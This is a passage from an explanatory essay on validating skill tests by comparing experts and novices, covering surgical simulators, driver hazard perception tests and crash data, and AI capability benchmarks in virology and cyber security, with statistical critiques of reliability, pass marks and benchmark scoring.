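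The final test also looked highly reliable. Participants went through the whole program twice, and the agreement between the two rounds was .89. If Teslak and colleagues calculated this across all 30 people, as seems likely, most of it comes from the gap between the groups. From the published means and standard deviations, about 82 per cent of the variance in scores is variance between students and radiologists. A reliability of .89 means that 11 per cent is error. That leaves 7 per cent for lasting differences between people in the same group, so reliability within a group is roughly

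7 ÷ (7 + 11) ≈ 0.4

This estimate is rough because it assumes that scores were about equally spread out in both rounds. But it is the relevant figure for ranking students against each other, and it is less than half the published figure.

The same caution applies to Cronbach's alpha, which was .93. If results on the 37 measures were unrelated to one another within each group, but the radiologists passed each measure 82 per cent of the time and the students 25 per cent, alpha for the pooled sample would still be about .90.

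Teslak and colleagues acknowledge that using groups so far apart is a limitation. They defend it as a way of discarding bad measures, since a measure that can't detect a large difference in skill won't detect a small one. That is a good reason for dropping 23 measures, but it doesn't show that the other 37 can detect small differences. Eighteen of the 37 involve labelling an organ or area, and Teslak and colleagues suggest that students may have failed these partly because they knew less anatomy. Junior doctors learning to scan will know more anatomy than third-year students and will differ less in how much they know, so these measures may do little to distinguish one junior doctor from another.

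### What happened to the people in the middle

Two other studies included an intermediate group. In *Using a novel virtual-reality simulator to assess performance in lumbar puncture* (2023), Xie, Grimstrup and colleagues tested 73 medical students with no training in the procedure, 18 residents who had taken a course and done one to three punctures on patients, and 19 physicians who had done more than 50. Everyone performed the same simulated puncture twice, with automatic feedback in between.

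Nielsen, Clausen and colleagues (2022), in *Can virtual-reality simulation ensure transthoracic echocardiography skills before trainees examine patients?*, studied ultrasound scanning of the heart through the chest wall. The 16 novices had done at most 19 scans, the 10 intermediates 20 to 200, and the 10 experienced physicians more than 1,000. Participants could score up to 50 points for finding 17 standard views of the heart in each of two simulated patients, estimating how well the heart was pumping, naming the disease and taking an anatomy quiz.

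In the table, each figure is the more experienced group's lead in points, with the *p*-value after correction for multiple comparisons.

| Measure | Intermediates over novices | Experienced over intermediates | Experienced over novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lumbar puncture, first attempt | 4.71 (<.001) | −0.15 (.99) | 4.56 (<.001) |
| Lumbar puncture, second attempt | 2.17 (.11) | 2.82 (.12) | 4.99 (<.001) |
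| Lumbar puncture, mean of both | 3.44 (.003) | 1.33 (.55) | 4.77 (<.001) |
| Heart views, first patient | 5.7 (<.001) | 3.2 (.124) | 8.9 (<.001) |
| Heart views, second patient | 5.9 (<.001) | 3.9 (.037) | 9.8 (<.001) |
| Conclusions, first patient | 0.3 (.903) | 0.5 (.201) | 0.8 (.010) |
| Conclusions, second patient | 0.7 (.007) | 0.7 (.023) | 1.4 (<.001) |
| Anatomy quiz | 1.6 (.175) | 1.9 (.117) | 3.5 (<.001) |

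All eight comparisons between novices and experienced physicians were significant, but only two of the eight between intermediates and experienced physicians were. The simulators may still be able to separate the upper two groups, since studies this small can easily miss a real difference. With about 18 people per group, a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if *d* is about 0.9 or more, and with ten per group *d* has to be nearly 1.3. On the second lumbar puncture, the physicians' lead over the residents could plausibly have been anything from −0.5 to 6.2 points. In the heart study, the published means add up to about 25 points for novices, 40 for intermediates and 50 for experienced physicians, so the upper two groups probably do differ.

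The content of the lumbar puncture test makes its result more worrying. The simulator records 59 measures, and Xie and colleagues kept the 25 that were neither too easy nor too hard and that distinguished between higher- and lower-scoring participants. Ten of these cover disinfection and sterile technique, and the rest cover working out the diagnosis, preparing the patient and equipment, marking the site and giving local anaesthetic. None covers putting the needle into the spine. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the test is unbalanced and attribute this partly to the simulator's poor tactile feedback. A resident who had recently taken a course might know the disinfection routine as well as a physician who had done 50 punctures, which could explain the tie on the first attempt. The test is worryingly close to Cook and Hatala's hypothetical suturing test, which measures only sterile technique.

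However, pooling the three groups raised this test's reliability only slightly. Scores on the first and second attempts correlated .66 across all 110 people, and removing the differences between the group averages lowers the correlation only to about .61. The groups overlapped a great deal, so most of the variation was between people with similar experience. The test evidently measures something stable about individuals, although it may not be skill with a needle.

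The heart test has the opposite problem. Experienced physicians scored nearly full marks, and on the second patient all ten got every view and both conclusions right, so those scores cannot rank them. This may not matter to Nielsen and colleagues, who want to certify trainees, but it rules out using the test to find the best of several experienced doctors.

Even these comparisons leave out some of the people examiners would find hardest to judge. Nobody in the lumbar puncture study had done between 4 and 50 punctures, and nobody in the heart study had done between 201 and 1,000 scans.

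### Pass marks drawn between the same two groups

Like the wrist-fracture study, the ultrasound, lumbar puncture and heart studies used the contrasting groups method, which sets the pass mark where the score distributions of novices and experts cross. Each study then reported how many novices would pass and how many experts would fail.

Those error rates follow almost entirely from the size of the gap. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with equal spread, the distributions cross halfway between the means, and the share of each group on the wrong side is the area of a standard normal curve below −*d*/2. The formula comes close to the published results:

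| Simulator | *d*, novices and experts | Errors the formula predicts | Errors reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal ultrasound | 5.7 | 0.2 per cent | None among 30 people |
| Wrist fracture | 4.2 | 2 per cent | None among 23 people |
| Lumbar puncture, second attempt | 1.1 | 28 per cent | 30 per cent of novices passed, 26 per cent of physicians failed |

A reader who knows *d* therefore learns almost nothing from the number of errors. Setting the cut-off and counting the errors on the same people also tends to make the test look more accurate than it is. Pavlou and colleagues warn that choosing a diagnostic test's cut-off after seeing the data has this effect, especially in small studies.

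It matters more how many of the people who take the test the pass mark will misclassify. In the first worked example, a mark halfway between the groups would misclassify 8 per cent of experts and novices. Trainees who have finished a course might instead have true scores centred on that mark, with the same variance of 1 as in the other groups. If competence begins exactly at the mark, the test will wrongly pass or fail 25 per cent of these trainees, about three times the rate for experts and novices, because many more of them are near the mark.

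Teslak, Xie and Nielsen all intend their tests for mastery learning, in which trainees practise until they pass. This puts trainees near the cut-off by design and gives them repeated chances to pass by luck. If errors have a standard deviation of one point, a trainee whose true score is one point below the cut-off has a 16 per cent chance of passing on any one attempt. If she takes the test five times without improving, and her errors are independent, she has a 58 per cent chance of passing at least once. An examiner could reduce that chance by requiring two passes in a row.

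The method can also set an unexpectedly high pass mark. In the heart study, the experienced physicians' scores were so tightly bunched that the distributions crossed at 48 points out of 50. All ten experienced physicians passed, but every novice failed, and so did eight of the ten intermediates, some of whom may have scanned up to 200 patients. Nielsen and colleagues describe the test as a way to ensure basic competence before trainees examine patients, and a mark that most practising intermediates miss is high for that purpose. It may suit a training program, since trainees can keep practising, but the comparison doesn't show that someone who scores 45 is unsafe.

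### Classifiers trained on expert and novice labels

A machine-learning classifier learns a rule from labelled examples. Researchers can use a simulator to record dozens or hundreds of measurements of how people move, label each recording "expert" or "novice", and have the classifier find the combination of measurements that best reproduces the labels. When a new trainee uses the simulator, the classifier outputs the probability that she is an expert, which is easy to mistake for a measure of her skill.

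The program is trained to predict the label, which usually comes from a job title or a count of operations. It will use any measurement that helps, whether or not it has anything to do with the quality of the work. If the data included each person's age, for example, the program would probably give it a lot of weight. Less obvious clues could be how long people hesitate over the simulator's menus, or habits taught at the one hospital where all the experts work. Sensor drift could also help if the experts and students came in on different days. The designer of an ordinary score has to choose what to count and can be asked to defend the choice, whereas a classifier's measurements are weighted by how well they predict the labels, and it may be hard to see why they do.

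Small samples make it easy to get high accuracy by chance. With 30 people and 29 continuous measurements, there is nearly always a weighted sum that separates any two groups perfectly, even if the investigator assigned the labels by tossing a coin. Accuracy on the people used to train the program is therefore worthless as evidence, and investigators have to test the program on recordings not used to train it.

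The test recordings have to come from people the program wasn't trained on. Suppose 20 people each do an exercise ten times, and the investigator randomly sets aside a fifth of the 200 recordings for testing. Nearly everyone in the test set will also be in the training set, so the program can do well by recognizing how each person moves and assigning that person's label, without having learned anything that experts have in common. To prevent this, the investigator has to train the program on 19 people, test it on the twentieth, and repeat this for each person. Any selection of measurements also has to use only the training set. Choosing them on all 20 people first would let the test person's label influence the selection, much as the ultrasound study chose its 37 measures and tested them on the same 30 people.

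Holding out people also gives a more realistic idea of the sample size. If the program labels 18 of the 20 people correctly, its accuracy is 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 68 to 99 per cent. Treating 180 correct labels out of 200 recordings as if each came from a different person would narrow the interval to about 85 to 94 per cent.

Accuracy also needs to be compared with a baseline when the groups differ in size. In the lumbar puncture study, using the pass mark to separate novices from physicians correctly classifies 65 of the 92 novices and physicians, or 71 per cent. Labelling everyone a novice would be correct for 79 per cent. The pass mark is still more useful, because it correctly identifies 14 of the 19 physicians, while labelling everyone a novice identifies none. Investigators can avoid this problem by reporting accuracy separately for each group.

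Even a well-run test on new people doesn't show whether a program measures skill or only characteristics that usually accompany it. New experts will also tend to have grey hair and be used to the equipment, so a program that relies on these things will still tell experts from novices. Its accuracy will fall only on people whose skill doesn't match these characteristics, such as a clumsy senior surgeon or a gifted trainee. Most expert–novice samples contain few such people, and a program that judged their skill correctly would be marked wrong because the labels are based on experience.

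Spectrum bias affects these programs as well. Pavlou and colleagues note that developers of image-reading AI in radiology typically start with case-control studies because they are convenient, and that this design may inflate the measured performance. Similarly, a classifier trained on students and consultants has no data on the trainees in between. It may give one third-year resident a 60 per cent probability of being an expert and her colleague 50 per cent, but its training data provide no evidence that she is better.

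Investigators can avoid part of the difficulty by having surgeons rate recordings without knowing who made them, then training the program to predict those ratings, rather than seniority, among residents in the same year. The program would learn the raters' mistakes, and its accuracy would probably look much less impressive, but seniority alone would no longer be enough to earn a high score.

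## Comparing simulator scores with real performance

A hospital can check simulator scores against ratings from surgeons who watch recordings of operations without knowing who performed them. It might test thirty third-year residents on the simulator, collect ratings of their next few operations, and see whether the residents who scored higher also get higher ratings. The residents have had about the same training, so seniority can't explain a correlation, but something else could, such as a general quickness that helps people with both tasks. The hospital also has to assume that the ratings reflect skill and that its residents resemble those elsewhere.

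The surgical simulator studies described so far didn't measure how participants performed in real operations. Road-safety researchers have looked at real-world performance for a test for new drivers. It helped that licensing authorities test very large numbers of people and police keep records of crashes.

### The hazard perception test

Hazard perception is the ability to notice a dangerous situation on the road before it fully develops. Since November 2002, British learners have had to watch short clips filmed from a driver's viewpoint and press a button when they see a hazard developing, such as a pedestrian about to step around an obstruction. Each hazard has a scoring window that opens when a skilled driver could first predict the hazard. A press at the start of the window earns five points, a press near the end earns one, and a later press earns none.

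In 2015, the licensing agency began replacing the filmed clips with computer-generated ones, which nobody had validated. *Validation of CGI hazard perception clips* (Helman, Weekley and Marino, 2025) tested their validity by comparing the scores of 105 drivers who had held a licence for at least ten years with those of 73 people who were learning or about to learn. Across 16 clips, the experienced drivers averaged 55.6 on a scale of 0 to 100 and the learners 48.3. The effect size (*d*) works out at about 0.43, so a randomly chosen experienced driver would outscore a randomly chosen learner only about 62 per cent of the time. The experienced drivers were also older, with an average age of 42 compared with 23 for the learners.

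Helman and colleagues call a link between scores and collisions the "gold standard" of validity for these tests. They explain that test developers usually start by comparing novice and experienced drivers because collisions are rare, so a study of them typically needs thousands of drivers and at least six to twelve months.

### Scores and later crashes

Horswill, Hill and Wetton (2015), in *Can a video-based hazard perception test used for driver licensing predict crash involvement?*, studied drivers who had taken the test in Queensland, Australia. They counted crashes in which the driver's car was moving, except during parking or reversing. Drivers who failed the test were 25 per cent more likely than those who passed to have such a crash in the following year (95 per cent confidence interval 6 to 48 per cent). They were also 17 per cent more likely to have had one before the test (interval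 6 to 29 per cent). Both estimates allow for age, sex and how much people drove.

These figures depend on a pass mark that Horswill and colleagues chose because it best separated drivers who crashed from those who didn't, which tends to exaggerate the difference. But *Literature Review on Hazard Perception Tests* (Raftery and Wundersitz, 2026) also reports, without relying on the pass mark, that drivers' risk of a crash in the following year rose by 21 per cent for each extra second they took to respond to hazards. The drivers reported their own scores and crashes, and they may not be typical because they volunteered for the study.

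Raftery and Wundersitz, who reviewed the research for the Australian and New Zealand road agencies, consider a New South Wales study the best evidence because it used official records. In that study, Boufous and colleagues (2011) linked 20,822 young drivers' test attempts to police-reported crashes. The British evidence comes from the Department for Transport's *Cohort II*, a six-year study that began with 42,851 learners. More than 10,000 new drivers answered its questionnaire six months after passing their practical test, and just under 2,000 did so after three years.

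| Where | Which drivers the researchers compared | Crashes in the following year or first year of driving |
|---|---|---|
| Queensland | Those who failed and those who passed | 25 per cent more likely among those who failed |
| New South Wales | Those who failed at least twice and those who passed first time | 1.83 times the risk among those who failed (interval 1.27 to 2.63) |
| Britain | The highest and lowest scorers among those who passed | 4.5 per cent fewer crashes among the highest scorers, leaving out low-speed manoeuvres |
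| California | Drivers with higher and lower scores in a training experiment | No correlation with police-reported crashes |

In New South Wales, the extra risk appeared only in men, whose risk was 2.5 times as high if they had failed at least twice. Raftery and Wundersitz suggest that people who fail repeatedly may have trouble with the language of the test or may take more risks in general. Either could explain some of the association even if the test doesn't measure hazard perception very well.

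The British study also compared people who qualified before and after the test became compulsory. According to Raftery and Wundersitz, those who had taken it reported 3 per cent fewer crashes of the relevant kind in their first year, though other accounts of the study give a much larger reduction. A reduction of either size is little evidence of what the scores measure, because a compulsory test can prevent crashes by making learners practise or by keeping those who fail under supervision for longer. Raftery and Wundersitz think this delay is probably the main way the test improves safety.

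These studies support a modest link between scores and crashes among new drivers, the people the test is meant for. That is much better evidence for extrapolation than the gap between learners and experienced drivers. But it doesn't make the test a good predictor of whether an individual will crash. If 10 per cent of those who pass have a crash within a year, a 25 per cent higher risk means that 12.5 per cent of those who fail will have one and 87.5 per cent will not.

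### Why real correlations can look weak

Crashes are a poor measure of how well someone drives. Raftery and Wundersitz note that a driver with excellent hazard perception can still be hit from behind or skid on a slippery road, while a bad driver may be lucky for years. Suppose that drivers average 0.1 crashes a year, that their underlying rates have a standard deviation of 0.05, and that chance determines when each crash happens. The variance in one year's crash counts is then about 0.0025 from lasting differences between drivers and 0.1 from chance. The reliability of the count is

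0.0025 ÷ (0.0025 + 0.1) ≈ 0.024

Even a perfect measure of each driver's underlying risk would correlate only √0.024, or about .16, with crashes in one year. A test that correlated .3 with underlying risk would correlate about .05 with crashes, and a study would need roughly 3,600 drivers to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that correlation. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a small study that finds no link to crashes is weak evidence against a test.

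An unreliable test has the same effect. *VicRoads hazard perception test can it predict accidents*, a report on the test used in the Australian state of Victoria, found that the test had low reliability, partly because it was short. Scores were still related to novice drivers' involvement in fatal and serious-injury crashes.

Researchers can choose a more frequent event as the criterion. Botzer and colleagues (2019) recorded hard braking by 33 students over six weeks and found that those who did worse on a hazard perception test braked hard more often. A more frequent event gives more data per driver, but hard braking is sometimes the right response to a hazard, so it is a less clear sign of bad driving.

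Range restriction can also weaken a correlation. It occurs when the people in a study vary less than the people about whom the investigator wants to draw a conclusion, and is the reverse of the inflation that comes from pooling novices and experts. If *r* is the correlation in the wider group and *u* is the standard deviation of test scores in the study divided by the standard deviation in the wider group, the correlation in the study will be about

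*u* × *r* ÷ √(1 − *r*² + *u*² × *r*²)

Suppose that simulator scores correlate .60 with operating ratings across all residents, but vary only half as much among third-years. The correlation among third-years will then be about .35. In studies of thirty third-years, the correlation would not be statistically significant slightly more than half the time, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the simulator didn't measure surgical skill.

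The British comparison of high and low scorers has a restricted range because it left out everyone who failed the test. In the wartime experiment on American pilots, the correlation between aptitude tests and training outcomes fell from .64 among all applicants to .18 among the 136 who met the usual standards. If those standards had selected exactly the top 13 per cent on the tests, the range-restriction formula predicts a correlation of .34. With 136 people, the confidence interval around .18 runs from about .01 to .34, so range restriction and chance together could be just enough to explain the drop.

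The relevant correlation depends on the decision. The air force would use the .64 to decide whether to test applicants at all. A commander choosing among pilots who had already met the standards would use the .18, and correcting it upwards would mislead him about how well the tests could rank them. Similarly, a supervisor ranking third-year residents needs the correlation among third-years, even if it is low.

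Investigators can also blame range restriction for a weak correlation when the test itself doesn't work. They can check this explanation by comparing the spread of simulator scores in their sample with the spread in the wider group. If the two are similar, restriction of the scores can't explain the weak correlation. They can also report the slope, which is how much the operating rating rises with each simulator point. If the relationship is a straight line, selecting people by their simulator scores shrinks the correlation but leaves the slope unchanged on average.

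### Agreement with similar tests and disagreement with others

A link between scores and crashes still doesn't establish whether the test measures skill at spotting hazards or caution. A driver who tolerates a lot of risk may see a hazard early but wait to press the button until a crash seems likely. Raftery and Wundersitz cite several studies in which people who judged a clip less hazardous also responded more slowly. Risk-takers probably crash more, so the scores could predict crashes even if they partly measured caution.

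In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring at least two qualities by at least two methods each, so that investigators can see how much of a correlation comes from the quality and how much from the method. The results can provide convergent evidence, which is agreement between different measures of the same quality, and discriminant evidence, which is weak or no correlation with measures of other qualities.

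For example, a hospital could measure suturing and sterile technique, each on a simulator and in the operating theatre. If simulator suturing scores correlate .50 with suturing in theatre, .30 with sterile technique on the simulator and .15 with sterile technique in theatre, they probably measure suturing skill specifically. If they instead correlate .15 with suturing in theatre and .60 with sterile technique on the simulator, they mostly reflect something the two simulated exercises share, perhaps ease with the equipment. An expert–novice comparison could give the same result in both cases.

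When scores from different methods agree, they are less likely to depend on the quirks of one device. But scores from two simulators could agree closely just because both have the same unrealistic handles, so the methods should be as different as possible. Discriminant evidence, which tests whether a score reflects some quality other than the intended skill, can rule out only the qualities that someone thought to measure.

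A second kind of hazard test, the hazard prediction test, could provide this evidence. The screen goes black just as a hazard begins to develop, and the driver says what happens next. Drivers don't have to decide when a situation is dangerous enough to press a button, so their tolerance of risk should affect their scores less.

Raftery and Wundersitz describe two studies that used the same clips to compare a prediction test with a button-press test. In 2019, Ventsislavova and colleagues tested drivers in Spain, China and Britain. Experienced drivers did better than novices at predicting what would happen, but not at pressing the button. In 2021, Crundall and colleagues found that experienced British drivers did better on both tests, with a larger effect on the button-press test. Neither study gave both tests to the same people, so neither could show whether drivers who predict hazards well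 also respond to them early. Giving the same drivers both tests and a questionnaire about risk would be more informative. If button scores correlated much more strongly with prediction scores than with attitudes to risk, caution would become a less likely explanation for the link with crashes.

### Experiments on practice

Experiments can rule out explanations that correlations leave open. *Conducting Studies of Transfer of Learning* (Payne, 1982), a guide for US Air Force researchers, describes the usual design. One group of students practises in a simulator until they reach a set standard, then trains in the aircraft until they reach the standard required there. A control group trains only in the aircraft. If the researcher assigns students to the groups at random, differences in age, aptitude or confidence can't explain why one group learns faster on average.

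Payne gives two measures of the result. If the control group needs 10 hours in the aircraft and the simulator group needs 5, the percentage of transfer is

(10 − 5) ÷ 10 × 100 = 50 per cent

This leaves out the time the students spent in the simulator. The transfer effectiveness ratio includes it by dividing the aircraft hours saved by the simulator hours used. If the students spent 5 hours in the simulator, the ratio is (10 − 5) ÷ 5, or 1, so each simulator hour saved one aircraft hour. At the Black Hawk prices that Cross reported, simulator training would save money if the ratio were above about 0.24.

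Payne's advice is meant to find the largest transfer a simulator can produce. For instance, he tells researchers to avoid delays between simulator and aircraft training. This is a reasonable way to find out whether transfer is possible, but students on an ordinary course may wait weeks for an aircraft and therefore benefit less. The simulator group also gets extra instruction, so the basic design doesn't show that the simulator was better than spending the same hours in a classroom.

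A successful transfer experiment shows that practice in a simulator helps people, but not that the simulator's scores rank them correctly. For example, practice in the Army's AH-1 helicopter simulator produced roughly 50 per cent transfer on Payne's measure, although skilled instructors had scored badly in it.

The reverse can also happen: training can raise test scores but have little effect on real performance. In 2002, TRL, a British transport research organisation, argued that if hazard perception is related to accidents and people can improve it, then training learners on a large scale could reduce accidents. This hypothesis is sensible, but it doesn't follow from those two premises, because careful people may both score well and crash less, and teaching others to recognize hazards in clips may not make them more careful.

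Thomas and colleagues (2016) tested hazard perception training in California on drivers aged 16 to 18 who had just passed their driving test. In one 40-minute session, the trainees worked through nine dangerous situations, clicking on the places where a hazard might appear. Their hazard perception scores improved significantly, but Raftery and Wundersitz report no overall effect on crashes over the next year. Trained men crashed less than untrained men, while trained women crashed slightly, but not significantly, more than untrained women. The result in men needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it, because it appeared in only one subgroup. In the same experiment, hazard perception scores did not predict crashes, whether measured before or after training.

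Two other randomized experiments had more encouraging results. Roberts and colleagues (2021) gave a version of the same training to some of 5,306 newly licensed drivers. Trained drivers had fewer crashes than untrained ones in areas where more than 30 per cent of people were poor, but there was no difference in areas where fewer than 5 per cent were. Raftery and Wundersitz object that young people in poor areas may drive less. Random assignment partly answers this objection, because trained and untrained drivers in the same areas should have driven about the same amount unless the training changed how much they drove.

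Horswill and colleagues (2022) tested a longer course, with a half-hour online session each week for six weeks, and recorded participants' driving with cameras and motion sensors in their own cars. An average of eight weeks after the course, trained drivers braked heavily less often and spent less time speeding than an untrained group. The reduction in speeding suggests that the course affected more than hazard perception. Its videos of real crashes may have persuaded people to slow down.

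### Whether an expert–novice gap forecasts these results

Hazard perception tests have passed expert–novice comparisons, and researchers have also linked their scores to later crashes, which is a harder test of validity. The size of the expert–novice gap is a poor guide to whether a test is valid. Experienced drivers outscored learners by a *d* of only about 0.43 on the British clips, while surgeons outscored residents by a *d* of 4.2 on the wrist-fracture simulator, but the surgical study didn't compare scores with performance in real operations. A small gap evidently doesn't rule out a useful test, although the comparison is imperfect because the crash studies used other versions of the hazard test.

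To find out whether passing the comparison predicts real performance, researchers would need to follow up tests that failed it as well as tests that passed. They rarely do, because developers tend to repair or discard a test on which experts do no better than novices. Raftery and Wundersitz note that developers also use differences between novices and experienced drivers to choose clips, so a finished test is likely to pass. When the button test in the 2019 study failed to separate the groups, they suggested that the test might not be valid. That may be right, but if researchers set aside every test that fails, they can't learn whether such tests would have predicted crashes.

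When experts do not outperform novices, the result may also be harder to interpret once a test is in wide use. Helman and colleagues cite a study in which experienced motorcyclists responded to hazards later than novices unless they had taken advanced training, possibly because the novices had recently practised for the official test. In the *Cohort II* study, 96 per cent of candidates had used preparation materials. Helman and colleagues found no sign of a practice effect when they compared experienced drivers who had qualified before the test began with those who had qualified after, but the earlier group had been driving for longer, which could have hidden it.

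Learners outscored experienced drivers on two of the 18 hazards that Helman and colleagues tested, and the size of the gap varied a good deal among the rest. A licensing authority could record new drivers' responses to each hazard and their later crashes, then check whether the hazards on which experienced drivers had the largest lead were also the best at predicting crashes. It would have to include hazards with no gap, or with learners ahead, which developers would normally remove.

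## Experts and novices on simulated misuse tasks

Researchers can't check a test of attack skills against real attacks the way a licensing authority can check a driving test against a year of crashes. Biological attacks are rare, and researchers can't ask people to carry one out. They instead use misuse tasks, which are safe exercises that stand in for steps of an attack, such as answering a written question about a failed virology experiment or breaking into a simulated company network. Researchers give these tasks to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, and sometimes to people working with or without a model's help.

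AI developers use the results of simulated misuse tasks to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how its member firms set cyber capability thresholds above which a model may need further assessment or better protection. The firms must also consider how much the same capabilities help defenders. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation, runs its own tests to inform governments about the risks.

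Other researchers use test scores to estimate risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) divides the risk of cyber attack into the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely an attack is to succeed and how much harm it does. The paper first estimates these quantities for a world with little or no AI, then uses scores on two benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) as evidence of how far AI would raise them. Inferring a higher chance of a successful attack from a benchmark score is extrapolation, the step that expert–novice comparisons support least well.

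### What the experts are for

Experts' scores can show that a task is hard. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions, one in biology and one in chemistry. People with PhDs in relevant topics scored 38 per cent on the biology set and 48 per cent on the chemistry set, so the questions are harder than textbook exercises.

Expert scores also serve as the baseline for judging models. By 2025, the best models scored up to 60 per cent higher than the experts on the biology set, or about 61 per cent correct against the experts' 38. But the size of that lead depends on who the experts were. AISI counted PhD holders "or equivalent professionals", such as people with at least four years in biosecurity policy, who may know little about laboratory techniques. As an invented example, if a fifth of the experts were such people and averaged 20 per cent,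 the others would have averaged 42.5 per cent, and the best model's lead over them would be 43 per cent. A loose definition of "expert" can therefore make a model look better.

In cyber tests, AISI also grades the difficulty of a task by how much experience a person would need to complete it.

Each of these uses relies on the assumption that novices would do worse than experts, but researchers don't always test novices. The uses also conflict, because lower expert scores make the task appear harder but make the experts easier for a model to beat.

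### Questions chosen because experts do better

Test makers can build an expert–novice gap into a test by choosing questions that produce one. The best-known example is GPQA (Rein et al., 2023), a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, described in its full title as "Google-proof". Specialists wrote the questions, then other specialists and skilled people from different fields tried to answer them. The specialists got 65 per cent right and the non-specialists 34 per cent, although the non-specialists could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Random guessing would score 25 per cent.

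Developers usually report scores on a subset called Diamond, which contains the questions that both specialist checkers answered correctly and most of the non-specialists missed. This was a sensible way to select questions, because Rein and colleagues wanted ones whose answers a non-expert could not easily check. But because the questions were selected for the gap between specialists and non-specialists, that gap is not evidence of what they measure.

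Selecting questions by how experts and non-experts answered them can produce a large gap in scores even when the two groups know equally little. Suppose that each person, expert or not, would get a random half of 400 questions right. One expert and one non-expert try them all, and the test maker keeps only the questions that the expert got right and the non-expert missed. About 100 remain, on which the expert has scored 100 per cent and the non-expert zero. A new expert and a new non-expert would each score about 50 per cent on them. Real questions differ in how much specialist knowledge they require, so much of the gap on Diamond would probably remain with new people, but investigators would have to test them to find out how much.

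Models have long since outperformed the specialists. By the end of 2025, the best ones answered more than 90 per cent of the Diamond questions correctly, which leaves little room to tell them apart. A model's score is also hard to interpret, because the questions were selected so that non-specialists with a search engine would mostly fail where specialists succeeded, and a model trained on an enormous amount of scientific text belongs to neither group.

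### The Virology Capabilities Test

Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025 to measure how well models help with practical problems in virology laboratories. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that the best model in the original study scored 43.8 per cent, while virologists answering questions in their own areas scored 22.1 per cent. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that this model did better than 94 per cent of the virologists.

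The scoring rule makes such differences look large. Zhang and colleagues describe a format in which each question comes with four to ten statements, and the person or model has to pick out all the true ones. A single mistake loses the whole question. If every question had seven statements, someone who judged each one correctly 81 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would score 0.81⁷, or about 23 per cent. Someone who judged 89 per cent of the statements correctly would score about 44 per cent. On these simplified assumptions, a model with about twice the virologists' score judges only eight more statements in 100 correctly than they do. The rule may still be reasonable, since one bad decision can ruin an experiment, but the twofold difference reflects the scoring rule as much as the model's ability.

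The virologists scored low either because the questions are extremely hard or because specialists often disagree with the answer key. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, but other experts might still defend different answers. A test maker could check for such disagreement by showing virologists the answers to the questions they missed and asking whether they accept them.

Zhang and colleagues' study gives some reason to think the test measures knowledge of virology. Novices with internet access but no language models scored only 5.1 per cent. They had up to an hour and a half per question, whereas the experts had 15 to 30 minutes, so extra time can't explain why the experts did better. Other common explanations, such as familiarity with technical vocabulary, could still account for the gap.

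Newer models have extended their lead over experts. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that a model called Beam scored 52 per cent on the test's text-only questions, where experts scored 21.1 per cent. On the related Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, Beam scored 61 per cent and experts 31 per cent. The experts answered only questions matched to their expertise, while Beam's score covers the full test. The matching should have favoured the experts, unless their questions were harder than the rest.

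### Cyber tasks graded by experience

AISI sorts its cyber tasks into four levels, for technical non-experts, apprentices, practitioners and experts. A person typically needs less than a year of experience for apprentice tasks and more than ten years for expert tasks. In late 2023, models succeeded in fewer than 9 per cent of attempts at apprentice tasks. In 2025, the best models succeeded at them half the time, and AISI tested the first model that could complete an expert task. In April 2026, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Anthropic's model succeeded at expert tasks 73 per cent of the time.

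The figures for years of experience are imprecise. AISI wrote "10+ years", but the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced that a model had completed a task requiring "up to 10 years of experience", which matches AISI's wording only if the requirement is exactly ten years.

To check the levels, AISI could give the tasks to people with one, five and fifteen years of experience and see who completes them. Years would still be a crude scale, as they are for doctors. Someone who has spent two years taking apart malicious software may do better on a task of that kind than someone who has run company networks for fifteen. And if a model completes a task that people typically need ten years to learn, that doesn't show it has the other skills a person would usually have learned along the way. AISI points out that even its expert tasks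 test skills in isolation, while real attacks require dozens of connected steps.

AISI also grades tasks by how long experts take to complete them, which measures the task rather than a person's career. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, just over a third of the times come from experts whom AISI timed, and the rest are experts' estimates. The times for the longest tasks are the least certain, since only six tasks take eight hours or more and AISI has timed few people on them. These tasks matter most for the latest models, but Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so the tasks can no longer measure how much better the next model is.

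### Novices with and without language models

Zhang and colleagues tested whether models give novices uplift, meaning better performance than people who have only other resources such as the internet. They recruited 57 people who reported little or no experience with complex biology experiments and split them into two groups for different kinds of task.

Ten people, mostly with backgrounds such as English, film or sociology, answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models from one question to the next. The other 47 had a background in science or engineering and could program in Python. They did longer tasks, mostly involving coding. Each of them typically did one task, and the researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without models. Those working with models could use several leading ones from the first half of 2025, including OpenAI's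 o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compare the models' answers.

The alternating design avoids the main weakness of expert–novice comparisons. The same ten people were scored with and without models, so their age, schooling and vocabulary can't explain the difference. However, they knew which condition they were in, and ten people is a small sample for drawing conclusions about novices in general. Some participants across the two groups had also evaluated language models before and may have been better at using them than most novices.

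The study used eight task sets. The table gives the average scores, in per cent, that Zhang and colleagues report in their text for seven of them.

| Task set | Time limit per task | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts without models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours | 5.1 | 27.7 | 22.2 | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours | 10.4 | 41.3 | 31.0 | 41.1 (average) |
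| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours | – | 25.3 | 32.5 | 49.2 (best) |
| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | 1.5 hours | – | 42.2 | – | 60.5 (best) |
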